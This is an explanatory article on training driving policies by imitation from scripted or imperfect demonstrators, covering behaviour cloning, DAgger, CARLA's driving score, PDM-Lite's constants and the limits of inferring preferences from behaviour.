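# Learning to drive from scripted or imperfect demonstrators, and whether their biases carry over

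## Learning to drive from demonstrations

Imitation learning is a family of methods for building a controller from recordings of a person or program doing the task. In driving, each recording pairs the car's sensor readings with what the driver did at that moment, and a neural network learns to predict the driver's action from the readings. The trained network is a policy, a rule that maps what a driver observes to an action or a short planned path. The recorded driver is called the demonstrator, and the trained policy is called the learner. Research papers usually call the demonstrator an "expert", even when it drives badly. In the simplest version, the demonstrator is the learner's only source of information about how to drive, so it matters how much of the demonstrator's driving style, including its faults, the learner copies.

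Learning to drive from demonstrations dates back at least to the late 1980s, when Dean Pomerleau drove Carnegie Mellon's NavLab vehicle while a small network called ALVINN learned to predict his steering from coarse camera images. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) traces the approach from ALVINN to 2016, when the chip maker NVIDIA trained a much larger network to steer a commercial car on highways and residential roads. CARLA, the simulator in which much of the research now takes place, came out in 2017.

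### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning is supervised training of a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the observation. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, write the training problem as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(o_i),\,a_i\big), \qquad \ell = (s-s_i)^2+\lambda\,(g-g_i)^2 .$$

Here $o_i$ is the observation at the $i$-th recorded moment, and $a_i$ is the demonstrator's action, which consists of a steering angle $s_i$ and an acceleration $g_i$. The policy $\pi_\theta$ has adjustable weights $\theta$ and predicts $s$ and $g$. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much acceleration counts relative to steering. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the total difference between the predictions and the demonstrator's actions over all recorded moments. Many newer systems predict points along a path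 and use absolute instead of squared differences, but the principle is the same.

The formula has no term for collisions, traffic law or comfort. It treats whatever the demonstrator did as correct and weights every recorded moment equally, which can cause problems when most moments show the same kind of driving. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) collected a balanced set of 448 recordings of left turns, right turns and straight crossings, but 89% of the training samples still showed straight driving, because a car spends most of a 30-second recording approaching the junction or leaving it. Late in training, the error on left turns was about 2.6 times the error on straight road.

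Behaviour cloning also assumes that the observation determines the action. This assumption fails at junctions, where the same camera image may precede a left or right turn depending on where the driver is going. Codevilla and colleagues therefore gave the network a navigation command, such as "turn right at the next intersection", as an extra input, and most later systems have used something similar. The command only specifies the route, so it is still a problem when the demonstrator acts on other knowledge that the learner's sensors cannot supply.

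### Covariate shift

Suppose a demonstrator always stays within a few centimetres of the lane centre. The learner copies this well but steers slightly too far right on a few frames, and the car ends up 20 cm off centre. The lane markings now appear in a different place in the camera image. The recordings contain no such view, so they don't show the small correction to the left that the car needs. The network still outputs a steering angle, quite possibly the near-zero one that fits most of its training data, and the car keeps drifting to where the view is even less like the recordings.

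Covariate shift is the difference between the situations in the training data and those the learner's own driving leads to. Training minimises the average error on the training data, but the outcome of a drive depends on the errors the learner makes in the situations it gets into. One error makes the next more likely, and in the worst case the expected number of errors grows with the square of the length of the drive.

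A weak network or too little data does not always explain why a cloned driving policy fails. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a policy on a person's laps in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space so that a kart can fall off. Adding more laps did not reduce the falls, because the person's laps were all much alike and did not show how to get back from the edge. The textbook chapter *An Invitation to Imitation*, from Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning, adds that the error on held-out recordings was close to the training error. The cloned policy failed three or four times a lap even though nothing was wrong by the usual standards of supervised learning.

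Current models drive far better than that kart but still show the effect. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of turns in photorealistic simulators. When one model received views from a recorded human drive through various junctions, its plan strayed more than a metre sideways from the human path on 2–3% of frames. When the model did the driving, the figure was 12%. Drift on a straight road was mostly harmless because the models steered back. Inside junctions, small heading errors caused many failures. Rotating the car by 4° at the entry made a model fail between a fifth and a third of the turns it otherwise passed, while shifting the car sideways by 5 cm made it fail almost none.

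### Recording recoveries

One answer is to add the missing situations to the recordings. NVIDIA's car carried two extra cameras, shifted to the left and right, whose images look as if the car had drifted. The engineers paired these images with steering that would bring the car back. Codevilla and colleagues found that policies trained this way were not robust enough, so they added disturbance injection, in which software mixed a slowly varying error into the steering signal while a driver steered. In their example, the car drifts right for about a second, and the driver notices and brings it back over the next second and a half. The training labels record the driver's corrective steering without the injected error, so the learner isn't taught to copy the swerve.

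Disturbing the car during demonstrations is easy in a simulator, but Tampuu and colleagues point out that it may be too dangerous on a real road. The engineer must also guess which disturbances resemble the learner's own mistakes, and may guess wrong. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a policy on recordings in which software pushed the car off its line at a turn. The policy then recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a control policy trained for the same time without the new data. It did no better than the control on turns without pushes.

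### DAgger

The other standard answer lets the learner produce the situations and has the demonstrator label them. Ross and colleagues named the procedure DAgger, for dataset aggregation. It runs as follows:

1. Record the demonstrator driving and train a first policy on the recordings by behaviour cloning.
2. Let that policy drive, and save every situation it reaches.
3. For each saved situation, note the action the demonstrator would have taken there. The car does not carry out this action; it serves only as a label.
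4. Add the new pairs of situation and action to all the earlier ones.
5. Train a new policy on the whole collection.
6. Go back to step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

A variant lets the demonstrator drive part of the time in early rounds, so that a poor first policy does not fill the dataset with situations a better one would never reach. Keeping the old data in step 4 stops the policy from losing what it learned before.

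After 15 rounds, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the kart track. A second experiment, in Super Mario Bros., is more relevant to inherited habits. The demonstrator was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, and it always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. This was a good habit, but it meant that the recordings never showed Mario right up against an obstacle, and the cloned controller often stayed stuck when it got there. The controllers trained with DAgger also got stuck at first, but they then received labels for those positions and learned to jump free.

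DAgger brings the learner closer to the demonstrator in more situations, but it doesn't improve the demonstrator. Step 3 treats the demonstrator's answers as correct even in situations it would never have got into by itself. Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *RoG-DAgger* with SimLingo, a camera-based driving model, and PDM-Lite, a hand-written program now commonly used as a demonstrator. They found that in the moments before SimLingo crashed, PDM-Lite's recommended plan would also have led to a collision in a fair number of cases, partly because the program mostly responds to danger by braking along a fixed path. They let PDM-Lite swerve, adjusted when it takes over, and restricted its view to what the learner's camera covers. Retraining SimLingo on the resulting data raised the share of test routes it completed without an infraction by 6 percentage points.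 It is hard to tell from this figure how much of the gain comes from DAgger itself and how much from the better demonstrator.

Gao and colleagues give a somewhat cleaner estimate of how much it helps to train on situations the learner itself reaches. They started from an open-source lane-keeping model that passed 19% of the turns in one simulator. Training on recorded drives raised this to 51%, and a further stage with DAgger raised it to 76%. When they left out the samples labelled in situations the policy had reached, the pass rate fell by 9 points in that simulator and by 14 and 15 points in two others. Data from the learner's own situations therefore accounts for a real part of the gain, though not all of it.

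### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test scores the policy's outputs one by one on recorded situations, which those outputs cannot change. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions determine what it observes next, as they would on a road, so covariate shift can make the policy drive worse. Closed-loop tests need a simulator or a real car and take far longer.

Open-loop and closed-loop results can disagree badly. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods by the average distance between the predicted path and the recorded one. The method with the smallest error came second to last when it had to drive. Over all seven, the rank correlation between error and closed-loop score was −0.36 (−1 would mean that a smaller error always went with better driving), which could easily be chance with so few methods. NAVSIM,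 a newer open-loop benchmark that checks each planned path for collisions, road edges and progress, predicted closed-loop scores much better, with a correlation of 0.90 over eight methods. But four models whose plans succeeded on 86–95% of NAVSIM's turns passed only 9–68% of turns in Gao and colleagues' closed-loop tests, even though those tests used a more lenient rule.

Another problem with using the older distance measures to study habits is that they score a learner by how closely it matches the recorded drive. A learner that reproduces a bad habit exactly gets a perfect score, while one that drives sensibly in a different way loses points. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists this penalty on valid alternatives among the structural reasons why open-loop and closed-loop results diverge.

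### CARLA and the driving score

CARLA is a free, open-source simulator of urban driving. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) built it because most research groups could not run even one robotic car, and because nobody can stage dangerous events such as a child running into the road. It renders streets, traffic, pedestrians and weather for simulated sensors. It also provides the exact position and outline of every moving object, the state of the traffic lights and the local speed limit. Such data are called privileged information because a demonstrator can use them but the learner's sensors cannot supply them.

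CARLA's main metric is the driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor. The factor starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction. Under the CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, hitting another vehicle multiplies the factor by 0.60, hitting a pedestrian by 0.50 and running a red light by 0.70. A car that covers 90% of its route and hits one vehicle scores 90 × 0.60 = 54. A second vehicle collision lowers the score to 90 × 0.36 = 32.4. The overall score is the average over all routes.

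When penalties were multiplied, a car could score higher by stopping early than by finishing the route. For example, a car that hits another vehicle once in every tenth of the route would score 20 × 0.36 = 7.2 if it stopped after two tenths, but 100 × 0.60¹⁰, or about 0.6, if it finished. According to the CARLA Leaderboard, entrants noticed this and began looking for the best moment to stop. Version 2.1, in force since March 2025, therefore adds penalties instead. The factor is now 1/(1 + the sum of the penalty points), and each vehicle collision adds 0.70 points. The same car now scores 8.3 for stopping early and 12.5 for finishing, while a car that completes 90% of the route with one collision scores 52.9 instead of 54. Scores from the two versions are not comparable.

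Route length also affects the score, because penalties multiply over the whole drive. SimLingo scores about 86 on Bench2Drive, which has 220 routes of roughly 150 metres each, and 22 on Longest6 v2, which has 36 routes of about two kilometres each. Both versions of the score also penalise a car for driving much slower than the traffic around it, so a cautious learner can lose points without hitting anything.

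### Programs as demonstrators

The first imitation learner in CARLA copied about 14 hours of human driving, but human demonstrators soon became the exception. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) notes that human driving is costly to collect in a simulator. A program with privileged information can do the job unattended. It needs no cameras, makes no perception errors and can repeat a rare situation many times. It can also answer the question in step 3 of DAgger for any situation, which a person can do only slowly and at some expense. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) names two popular sources of CARLA demonstrations, both of them privileged programs. PDM-Lite follows hand-written rules, and Think2Drive learned to drive by trial and error.

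*Learning by cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) made this arrangement popular. The researchers reasoned that a network trained directly on camera images has to learn to see and to act at the same time, so they split the two tasks. In the first stage, a network learned to drive from an overhead map showing the true positions of lanes, lights, vehicles and pedestrians. It copied about four hours of driving by a hand-written autopilot. Shifting and rotating the map during training gave it practice at returning to the lane. In the second stage, this "privileged agent" became the demonstrator for a network that had only a forward-facing camera, its speed and a navigation command.

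Splitting the work did not help by itself. The gains came from what one can ask of a privileged agent. It can label situations that the camera network has reached, as in DAgger, and it can give a path for each of the four navigation commands in every frame, including those the car was not following. Chen and colleagues measured each addition in a town and weather that were absent from the training data:

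| How the camera network learned | Routes completed |
|---|---|
| Copying the autopilot directly | 20% |
| Copying the privileged agent on recorded drives | 16% |
| The same, with labels in situations the learner reached | 64% |
| Recorded drives only, with labels for all four commands | 96% |
| Both additions | 100% |

The 20% result is a slightly unfair measure of direct copying, because these recordings contained no injected disturbances, which earlier work had relied on heavily. The benchmark was also lenient, since it did not count collisions as failures.

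Later systems often drop the intermediate network and train the camera policy directly on the program's driving. Either way, training starts from hand-written rules, which can be poor. A stricter test on a newer version of CARLA, with dense traffic in the unfamiliar town, counted serious collisions as failures. The built-in autopilot completed about 60% of its routes in that test, the privileged agent 46% and the camera network 51%.

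## How a hand-coded driver works and where its habits come from

A scripted demonstrator follows rules and constants that a programmer wrote. People often can't explain why they brake early or keep to one lane, but in a program one can usually find the line or number responsible. PDM-Lite, the program behind much recent work in CARLA, takes its speed rule from traffic research. MOBIL, a lane-change rule from the same field, has a single constant that produces a preference for one lane.

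### Speed and following distance

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is a formula for how strongly a driver accelerates or brakes behind another vehicle. Treiber and Kesting (2010), in *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator*, write it as

$$\frac{dv}{dt}=a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right],\qquad s^*=s_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}} .$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ the speed it would choose on an empty road, $s$ the gap to the vehicle in front and $\Delta v$ the speed at which that gap is closing. The constant $a$ is the maximum acceleration, $b$ is a comfortable deceleration, and $\delta$ controls how early the acceleration tapers off as the car nears $v_0$. The desired gap $s^*$ consists of a standstill gap $s_0$, the distance the car covers during a time headway $T$, and an extra distance for closing in on a slower vehicle.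 On an empty road the last term in the bracket vanishes and the car speeds up to $v_0$. In traffic, braking grows with the square of $s^*/s$.

Suppose the standstill gap is 10 m, the headway is 1.5 s, and both vehicles drive at 12.5 m/s (45 km/h). The closing term is zero because the speeds are equal, so the desired gap is 10 + 12.5 × 1.5 = 28.75 m. Changing only the headway, to 1.0 s, shortens the desired gap by 6.25 m to 22.5 m.

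The car settles at a gap larger than the desired one. Its acceleration reaches zero at $s^*/\sqrt{1-(v/v_0)^\delta}$, which is about 40 m in the first case if $v_0$ is 15 m/s and $\delta$ is 4. Treiber and Kesting list it as a minor flaw of the model that simulated drivers near their desired speed leave much more room than $T$ implies. Estimating the headway from recordings of this car would give 2.4 s instead of 1.5 s.

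The other constants also correspond to habits. If the vehicle in front is 5 m/s slower, $a$ is 1 m/s² and $b$ is 2 m/s², the closing term adds 22 m to the desired gap. Doubling $b$ cuts this to under 16 m, so the car starts braking later and has to brake harder.

*Agents for Traffic Simulation* (Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, 2008) uses the same formula for traffic lights, by placing an imaginary stationary vehicle at a light where the driver should stop. For example, if a car is doing 50 km/h and is 50 m from a light that turns amber, the formula gives an initial braking of about 3.6 m/s². The car stops if the program's braking limit is 4 m/s², but drives through the amber light if the limit is 2 m/s².

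### Lane changes

The same three researchers introduced MOBIL in 2007. The name stands for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes". The rule compares the accelerations that the IDM, or a similar formula, gives before and after a possible change. The car changes lanes if

$$g_c+p\,(g_n+g_o)>\Delta a_{\text{th}} .$$

The subscript $c$ stands for the car that may change lanes, $n$ for the vehicle that would be behind it in the new lane, and $o$ for the vehicle behind it now. Each $g$ is that vehicle's acceleration after the lane change minus its acceleration before. The threshold $\Delta a_{\text{th}}$ prevents lane changes for trivial gains. A separate safety condition rules out any lane change that would force the new follower to brake harder than about 4 m/s².

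The politeness factor $p$ sets how much the other two drivers count. Suppose a lane change would increase the driver's acceleration by 0.6 m/s², reduce the new follower's by 1.2 m/s² and leave the old follower's unchanged. With $p=0$, the left-hand side is 0.6, so the car changes lanes if the threshold is 0.1. With $p=0.5$, it is zero, so the car stays. Georgantas (2016), in *Vehicle path and traffic flow optimization via lane changing*, notes that a driver with $p$ above 1 would move to a worse lane if this helped the followers enough.

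So far the rule treats left and right alike, but most European countries require drivers to keep right. In the asymmetric version of MOBIL, Treiber and Kesting therefore add a bias $a_{\text{bias}}$ to the threshold for a move to the left and subtract it for a move to the right. The table shows the effect of a 0.3 m/s² bias when the threshold is 0.1 m/s². "Gain" means the whole left-hand side of the rule.

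| Version | Gain needed to move left | Gain needed to move right |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | more than 0.1 m/s² | more than 0.1 m/s² |
| Bias of 0.3 m/s² | more than 0.4 m/s² | more than −0.2 m/s² |

The negative figure means that the car moves right even if it loses a little acceleration by doing so. On an empty road, changing lanes gains nothing, so a car in the left lane moves right and stays there. This works only if the bias is larger than the threshold, a condition that *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic* (Le Maitre and Prorok, 2020) includes in its list of MOBIL's constants.

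In the earlier example, the car is driving at 12.5 m/s behind a vehicle at the same speed, the left lane is empty, nobody is behind, and $a$ is 1 m/s². Moving left would remove the braking term, so the gain is $(28.75/s)^2$. Without the bias, the car moves left at any gap below about 91 m, but with it the gap must be below about 45 m. With a headway of 1.0 s, that threshold is 36 m, so the headway, which sets following distance, also affects how long the car stays in the right lane.

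Knoop (2014), in *Lateral driving behaviour*, a lecture at Delft University of Technology, adds a second European rule. The rule caps a car's acceleration in the right lane at what the traffic in the left lane allows, so the car gains nothing by passing on the right.

The bias is a lane preference, coded to reflect a traffic law. A programmer in Britain would reverse its sign. The recordings contain only the resulting positions, so a learner trained on them gets hours of driving in the right-hand lane but no information about the law behind it.

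### PDM-Lite, stage by stage

CARLA's Leaderboard 2.0 introduced 38 kinds of traffic scenario, but *PlanT 2.0* (2025) notes that it came without a public demonstrator that could drive them. PDM-Lite provided one. Zimmerlin (2024), in *Tackling CARLA Leaderboard 2.0 with End-to-End Imitation Learning*, calls it the first published rule-based system that can solve all 38. An appendix to *DriveLM* (2023), a paper on answering questions about driving scenes, describes PDM-Lite's six stages.

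The program first searches for a route. The simulator supplies target points up to 200 m apart, and a standard search algorithm, A*, connects them on the town's map with a line of points 10 cm apart. This line determines the lane, so the program does not compare lanes as MOBIL does. Where an accident, roadworks or a parked car will block the way, the program shifts a short piece of the line sideways towards the next lane. It can do this because it has the obstacle's location in advance. *CaRL* (2025) points out that PDM-Lite reads scenario data that no existing perception system could supply.

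The swerve is part of the route, so its shape does not depend on the traffic. The car may wait for a gap, but it then passes the same kind of obstacle along nearly the same path every time. Human drivers would pull out earlier or later depending on their speed and what they could see. Recordings of PDM-Lite have little of this variety, so a learner can memorise the path.

In the second stage, the program forecasts the movement of other road users within 50 m over the next two seconds, in steps of a twentieth of a second. It assumes that vehicles hold their current steering, throttle and brake and that pedestrians keep their speed. Until a car waiting in a side road pulls out, the program therefore predicts that it will stay still. Forecasts like this can lead to collisions. An earlier program with a similar method, described in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023), stops only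 once a pedestrian starts to move forward, which is too late to avoid a collision when the car is travelling at 8 m/s.

The third stage proposes a speed by applying the IDM separately to every vehicle, pedestrian, stop sign and red or amber light on the path ahead and taking the lowest result. With nothing ahead, the program drives at 72% of the speed limit, which is 36 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. Zimmerlin reports that this is fast enough in practice to avoid CARLA's penalty for slow driving. But *CaRL* found that the program incurred many of these penalties on the two-kilometre routes of Longest6 v2, though its low speed may also have helped it avoid collisions. The penalty depends on the speed of surrounding traffic, so a percentage that works on one set of routes may be too low on another.

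PDM-Lite's following distances are short. Behind another vehicle, its standstill gap is 4 m and its headway is 0.25 s, so when both travel at 12.5 m/s, its desired gap is about 7 m, a quarter of the 28.75 m in the earlier example.

Zimmerlin changed several constants because the first version braked early and then crept up to pedestrians, lights and obstacles. He wanted it to brake later and more sharply:

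| Constant | First version | Retuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Headway to pedestrians, traffic lights and stop signs | 0.5 s | 0.1 s |
| Headway to road obstacles | 0.25 s | 0.1 s |
| Standstill gap to road obstacles | 0.1 m | 2 m |
| Standstill gap to traffic lights | 5 m | 6 m |
| Comfortable deceleration above 6.02 m/s | 20 m/s² | 3.72 m/s² |
| Comfortable deceleration below 6.02 m/s | 20 m/s² | 8.7 m/s² |
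| Maximum acceleration | 11 m/s² | 24 m/s² |
| Time limit for integrating the IDM | 1.0 s | 0.05 s |

Some of these values are physically impossible for an ordinary car. Someone adjusted the settings until the driving looked right, and their effects partly cancel. For a car approaching a stationary pedestrian at 10 m/s, the desired gap was 4 + 5 + 3.4 = 12.4 m in the first version and is 4 + 1 + 5.3 = 10.3 m after retuning. The shorter headway removes 4 m, and the new acceleration and deceleration constants add back about 2 m.

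The last row may matter more than this two-metre difference. The program gets its target speed by running the IDM forward in time. Running it forward by a whole second lowers the target before the car needs to slow down, whereas 0.05 s is a single simulation step.

*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) compares the two versions on the same route. The first slows down for a pedestrian who is about to step into the road, even while a parked vehicle still hides them. The retuned version keeps going, then brakes sharply and stops roughly 4 m in front of the pedestrian, which matches the standstill gap in the code. Both versions hit pedestrians equally often, so their safety records give no reason to prefer either, but the choice turned out to matter a great deal for learners.

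In the fourth stage, the program simulates its own car for two seconds at the proposed speed. In the fifth, it checks whether the car's outline overlaps the forecast outline of any other vehicle, except the one the car is following and any that would hit it from behind. If there is an overlap, the program sets the target speed to zero without trying a slightly lower speed or a different path. Zhong and colleagues ran into this limitation when they used PDM-Lite to correct a learner's mistakes.

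The check also helps explain the program's small clearances. It tests only for overlap, so it treats a pass with 20 cm to spare the same as one with 2 m. If the first stage sets a path close to an obstacle, the check does not move the path farther away.

Zimmerlin found a bug in the original collision check. When the program predicted a collision, it set the target speed to zero. On the next frame, it simulated its own car with that zero target, found no collision and restored the original speed. The target therefore alternated between zero and normal speed each frame. Braking on every second frame was enough to stop the car, so the bug did not show in the demonstrator's scores. But the alternating values also served as training labels, and the learner averaged them into a moderate speed.

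The sixth stage turns the path and the target speed into steering, throttle and brake. The program steers towards a point on its path between 2.4 and 10.5 m ahead, depending on the car's speed. Steering towards a point ahead tends to make a car cut slightly inside a bend, so the choice of distance can also affect the recorded driving. The program sets the throttle and brake using a linear formula based on the current and target speeds.

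None of the six stages takes the weather into account, so the demonstrator never slows down for rain, even though the learner's camera shows it. *DriveLM* tested the program on 20 long validation routes, ten of which repeat the other ten in different weather. Differences between the repeats came only from the random behaviour of surrounding traffic.

PDM-Lite completed 91% of these routes on average, but its mean driving score was 36. On single-scenario routes in the same town, Zimmerlin and colleagues measured a score of 99, though they left out the penalty for slow driving. The gap is at least partly due to route length, since each long route contains around 100 scenarios.

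*PlanRL* (2026) reports that PDM-Lite uses different constants for different scenarios, which takes a lot of manual tuning. If PDM-Lite drives boldly in one scenario and timidly in another, that may simply be because someone adjusted a constant for one of them.

### The built-in autopilot and trained demonstrators

CARLA's built-in autopilot also follows hand-written rules and reads the simulator's internal state. According to *PRIBOOT* (2024), it drove well enough on the first Leaderboard to supply training data for some of the top entries. It struggles with the newer scenarios, such as overtaking an obstacle in its lane or making way for an emergency vehicle. Its recordings are therefore poor material for learning when and how to leave the lane to pass an obstacle.

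How a program chooses its route also affects the data. If a car has no destination and takes a random exit at each junction, the number of turns depends on the road layout and on chance. Turns take up little driving time even in recordings balanced for them, like Kieto's. PDM-Lite follows set routes, which gives researchers more control over the mix of situations. Zimmerlin and colleagues drew 50 short routes for each type of scenario, so that rare scenarios appeared as often as common ones.

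Older programs written for CARLA control speed more coarsely than PDM-Lite. The demonstrator in *TransFuser* (2022) also followed an A* path but had only three target speeds, so it had to switch between them to keep its distance from a slower vehicle. PDM-Lite can match the slower vehicle's speed.

Some demonstrators, such as Roach and Think2Drive, learn to drive by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions in the simulator and receives a numerical reward for the results. Their habits come from the reward and from what happened during training, so there is usually no single constant that causes a habit and could be changed to fix it. But *PlanRL* notes that a trained network offers a learner its internal features as well as its actions, while a rule-based program usually offers only actions. Chen and colleagues' privileged agent is also a network, but it learned by copying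 a hand-written autopilot, and *PlanRL* observes that such demonstrators still depend heavily on the program they copied.

A hand-coded demonstrator can drive better than a trained one. *CaRL* compared its planner, trained by reinforcement learning, with the hand-coded PDM-Lite on Longest6 v2. The trained planner ran about twice as fast, but PDM-Lite had the highest driving score of all the methods tested, 73, because it handled some of the dangerous scenarios more consistently.

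## Error, noise, habit and preference in a demonstrator

A driving score of 73 means that PDM-Lite still makes mistakes, but the number doesn't show what kind. For someone training a learner on its recordings the kind matters a good deal, because some faults shrink as the recordings pile up and others don't. One can write the demonstrator's action in a situation $s$ as

$$a = a^*(s) + b(s) + \varepsilon ,$$

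where $a^*(s)$ is the best action, $b(s)$ is a consistent departure from it and $\varepsilon$ is a random error that averages zero. Suppose the best position on a straight road is the lane centre, and a driver sits 15 cm to the right of it on average, wandering around that line with a standard deviation of 20 cm. Over 100 independent moments the random part of the average shrinks to about 2 cm, and over 10,000 to 0.2 cm. The 15 cm stays. (Neighbouring frames of a recording are not independent, so in practice this takes more data.)

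Not every imperfection fits neatly into $b$ or $\varepsilon$. The table distinguishes five.

| Imperfection | Driving example | Does more data from the same demonstrator remove it? | Does data from other demonstrators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | The driver's hands wander around the intended line | Yes, if the errors average out | Yes, on the same condition |
| General lack of skill | A novice misjudges gaps, brakes late and oversteers | No | Yes, if some drive better and the learner can tell which |
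| Systematic bias | A program never slows down for rain | No | Only if the others don't share the bias |
| Driving style that costs nothing | One driver brakes early and gently, another late and firmly, and both stop in time | No | No, it adds other styles |
| Reliance on information the learner lacks | A program moves over for roadworks that the camera can't see yet | No | Only if the others act on what the learner can see |

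Noise is easier to correct than consistent error. Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, recommend asking a demonstrator whose answers vary for several labels in the same situation, then averaging them or taking a vote. This doesn't help with a program that gives the same wrong answer every time.

Lack of skill is harder to define, because a novice does many things right. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats each demonstrator's data as a mixture in which a share $\alpha$ of the samples comes from an optimal policy and the rest from a poor one. A novice might have an $\alpha$ of 0.3 and a good driver 0.9. The poor policy can be systematic. A novice who brakes late does so in much the same way each time, so more recordings of that novice only describe the late braking more exactly. Recordings of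 other drivers help mainly because those drivers differ from the novice. In tests with simulated walking and swimming robots, the method's first stage picked out good samples almost perfectly when the demonstrators' $\alpha$ values ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. When all six demonstrators had an $\alpha$ between 0.05 and 0.15, only 43–79% of the samples it marked as good were good.

When the demonstrator is a program, bias and missing information often come from how it handles the future. Gawas and colleagues distinguish demonstrators that ignore the future, use a single prediction, have full information about what will happen, or plan for several possibilities. PDM-Lite combines two of these, since it uses a single prediction of what other vehicles will do, which is a source of bias, but has the locations of roadworks in advance. In a clinic-booking problem, policies that copied a demonstrator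 planning for several possible futures did better than policies that copied one using a single prediction or full information. Booking patients is very different from driving, so I would not rely on that result here, but the distinction between kinds of demonstrator still applies.

Whether a driving style hurts performance depends on how performance is measured. PDM-Lite's low cruising speed is a style unless it incurs the penalty for slow driving, in which case it is a systematic bias. A style that doesn't hurt the demonstrator's performance can also hurt that of a learner who copies it. Zimmerlin and colleagues found that learners hit about a quarter as many pedestrians when they copied a late-braking version of PDM-Lite instead of an early-braking one.

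### The car in the right lane

Suppose a car spends an hour on a motorway with two lanes in each direction and stays in the right lane nearly all the time. At least four explanations fit:

- The driver is obeying a keep-right law. On this road that is no fault at all.
- The driver finds the slower lane more relaxing. This is a style, provided it costs no time that matters.
- The driver is a program with a lane constant like MOBIL's, which someone set for an earlier project and forgot. This is a systematic bias if the car sits behind lorries it should pass.
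- The driver will take an exit soon and wants to be in position. The learner may lack this information if its navigation command arrives only just before the exit.

A thousand more hours on the same stretch would leave all four standing. Recordings from other roads would do more:

| Explanation | A road where the law allows any lane | A motorway in Britain | No exit for the next 20 km |
|---|---|---|---|
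| Keep-right law | No preference | Left | Right |
| Taste for the slower lane | Right | Left | Right |
| Leftover constant | Right | Right | Right |
| Caution before an exit | Right, but only near an exit | Left, but only near an exit | No preference |

A road where drivers may choose any lane distinguishes a driver who keeps right because the law requires it from one who prefers the slower lane. A British road distinguishes that preference from a constant bias to the right, which would keep the car in the overtaking lane. The last column identifies the driver who is preparing to exit.

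These tests depend on assumptions about how a driver carries a habit from one road to another. Someone who has kept right for thirty years may do so even where no law requires it, which looks like a preference. A preference could also be for the right-hand side itself, in which case a test in Britain could not distinguish it from the constant. The tests can distinguish only between explanations specified in advance, and in general behaviour cannot identify the correct explanation without that help.

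### The argument that behaviour is not enough

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that try to work out a demonstrator's reward, meaning a numerical description of what the demonstrator wants, from what the demonstrator does. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this is impossible without assumptions that go beyond the behaviour. The first half of the argument is short:

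1. Assume that the observer knows the driver's whole policy $\pi$, including what the driver would do in situations that never came up.
2. Two hidden things produce the policy. One is a reward $R$. The other is a planner $p$, which turns the reward into actions and contains all the driver's reasoning and mistakes. So $p(R)=\pi$.
3. The observer sees only $\pi$. Every pair $(p,R)$ with $p(R)=\pi$ therefore fits the evidence perfectly.
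4. For any reward whatever, such a planner exists. One is the planner that ignores the reward and always outputs $\pi$.
5. So behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward.

Step 4 relies on an implausible driver, one whose wishes have no connection with their driving. The usual way to exclude such explanations is to prefer simpler ones, and the second half of the paper explains why this fails. It measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. By that measure, three implausible explanations each take only a few more lines than the policy itself: the driver wants nothing and just drives this way; the driver wants to perform exactly these actions and does so perfectly; or the driver wants to avoid exactly these actions and always does the opposite of what they want.

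If a planner $p$ and a reward $R$ fit the driver's behavior, then the opposite reward, $-R$, fits equally well when paired with a planner that flips the sign before planning. The second explanation needs only one extra operation, so simplicity can't distinguish a driver who wants to arrive safely from one who wants to crash but is consistently mistaken about how to do it.

The weakest part of the paper is its claim that the sensible explanation is longer than the silly ones. Mindermann and Armstrong state this as a conjecture and support it with informal arguments. They point out that a full account of human bias contains a lot of numerical detail, and that people's judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions. But the length of an explanation doesn't show that a shorter one exists. People's real wishes and mistakes might be the shortest way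 to generate their behaviour, just as the laws of physics may be the shortest way to generate what happens. This objection doesn't affect the argument from the reversed twin, which is about as short as whichever explanation is right.

Choosing the wrong reward can lead to poor performance. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a result showing that any policy chosen without knowing the reward will, for some reward, fall short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

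Christiano (2015), in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, had made a related point without the formalism. Even with unlimited computing power and a table of everything a person would do after any series of observations, we wouldn't know how to infer a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Predicting the person more accurately doesn't help, because even a perfect model would only reproduce their behaviour, including the mistakes. To do better than the person, we need a model of their mistakes to determine which parts of the behaviour to throw out.

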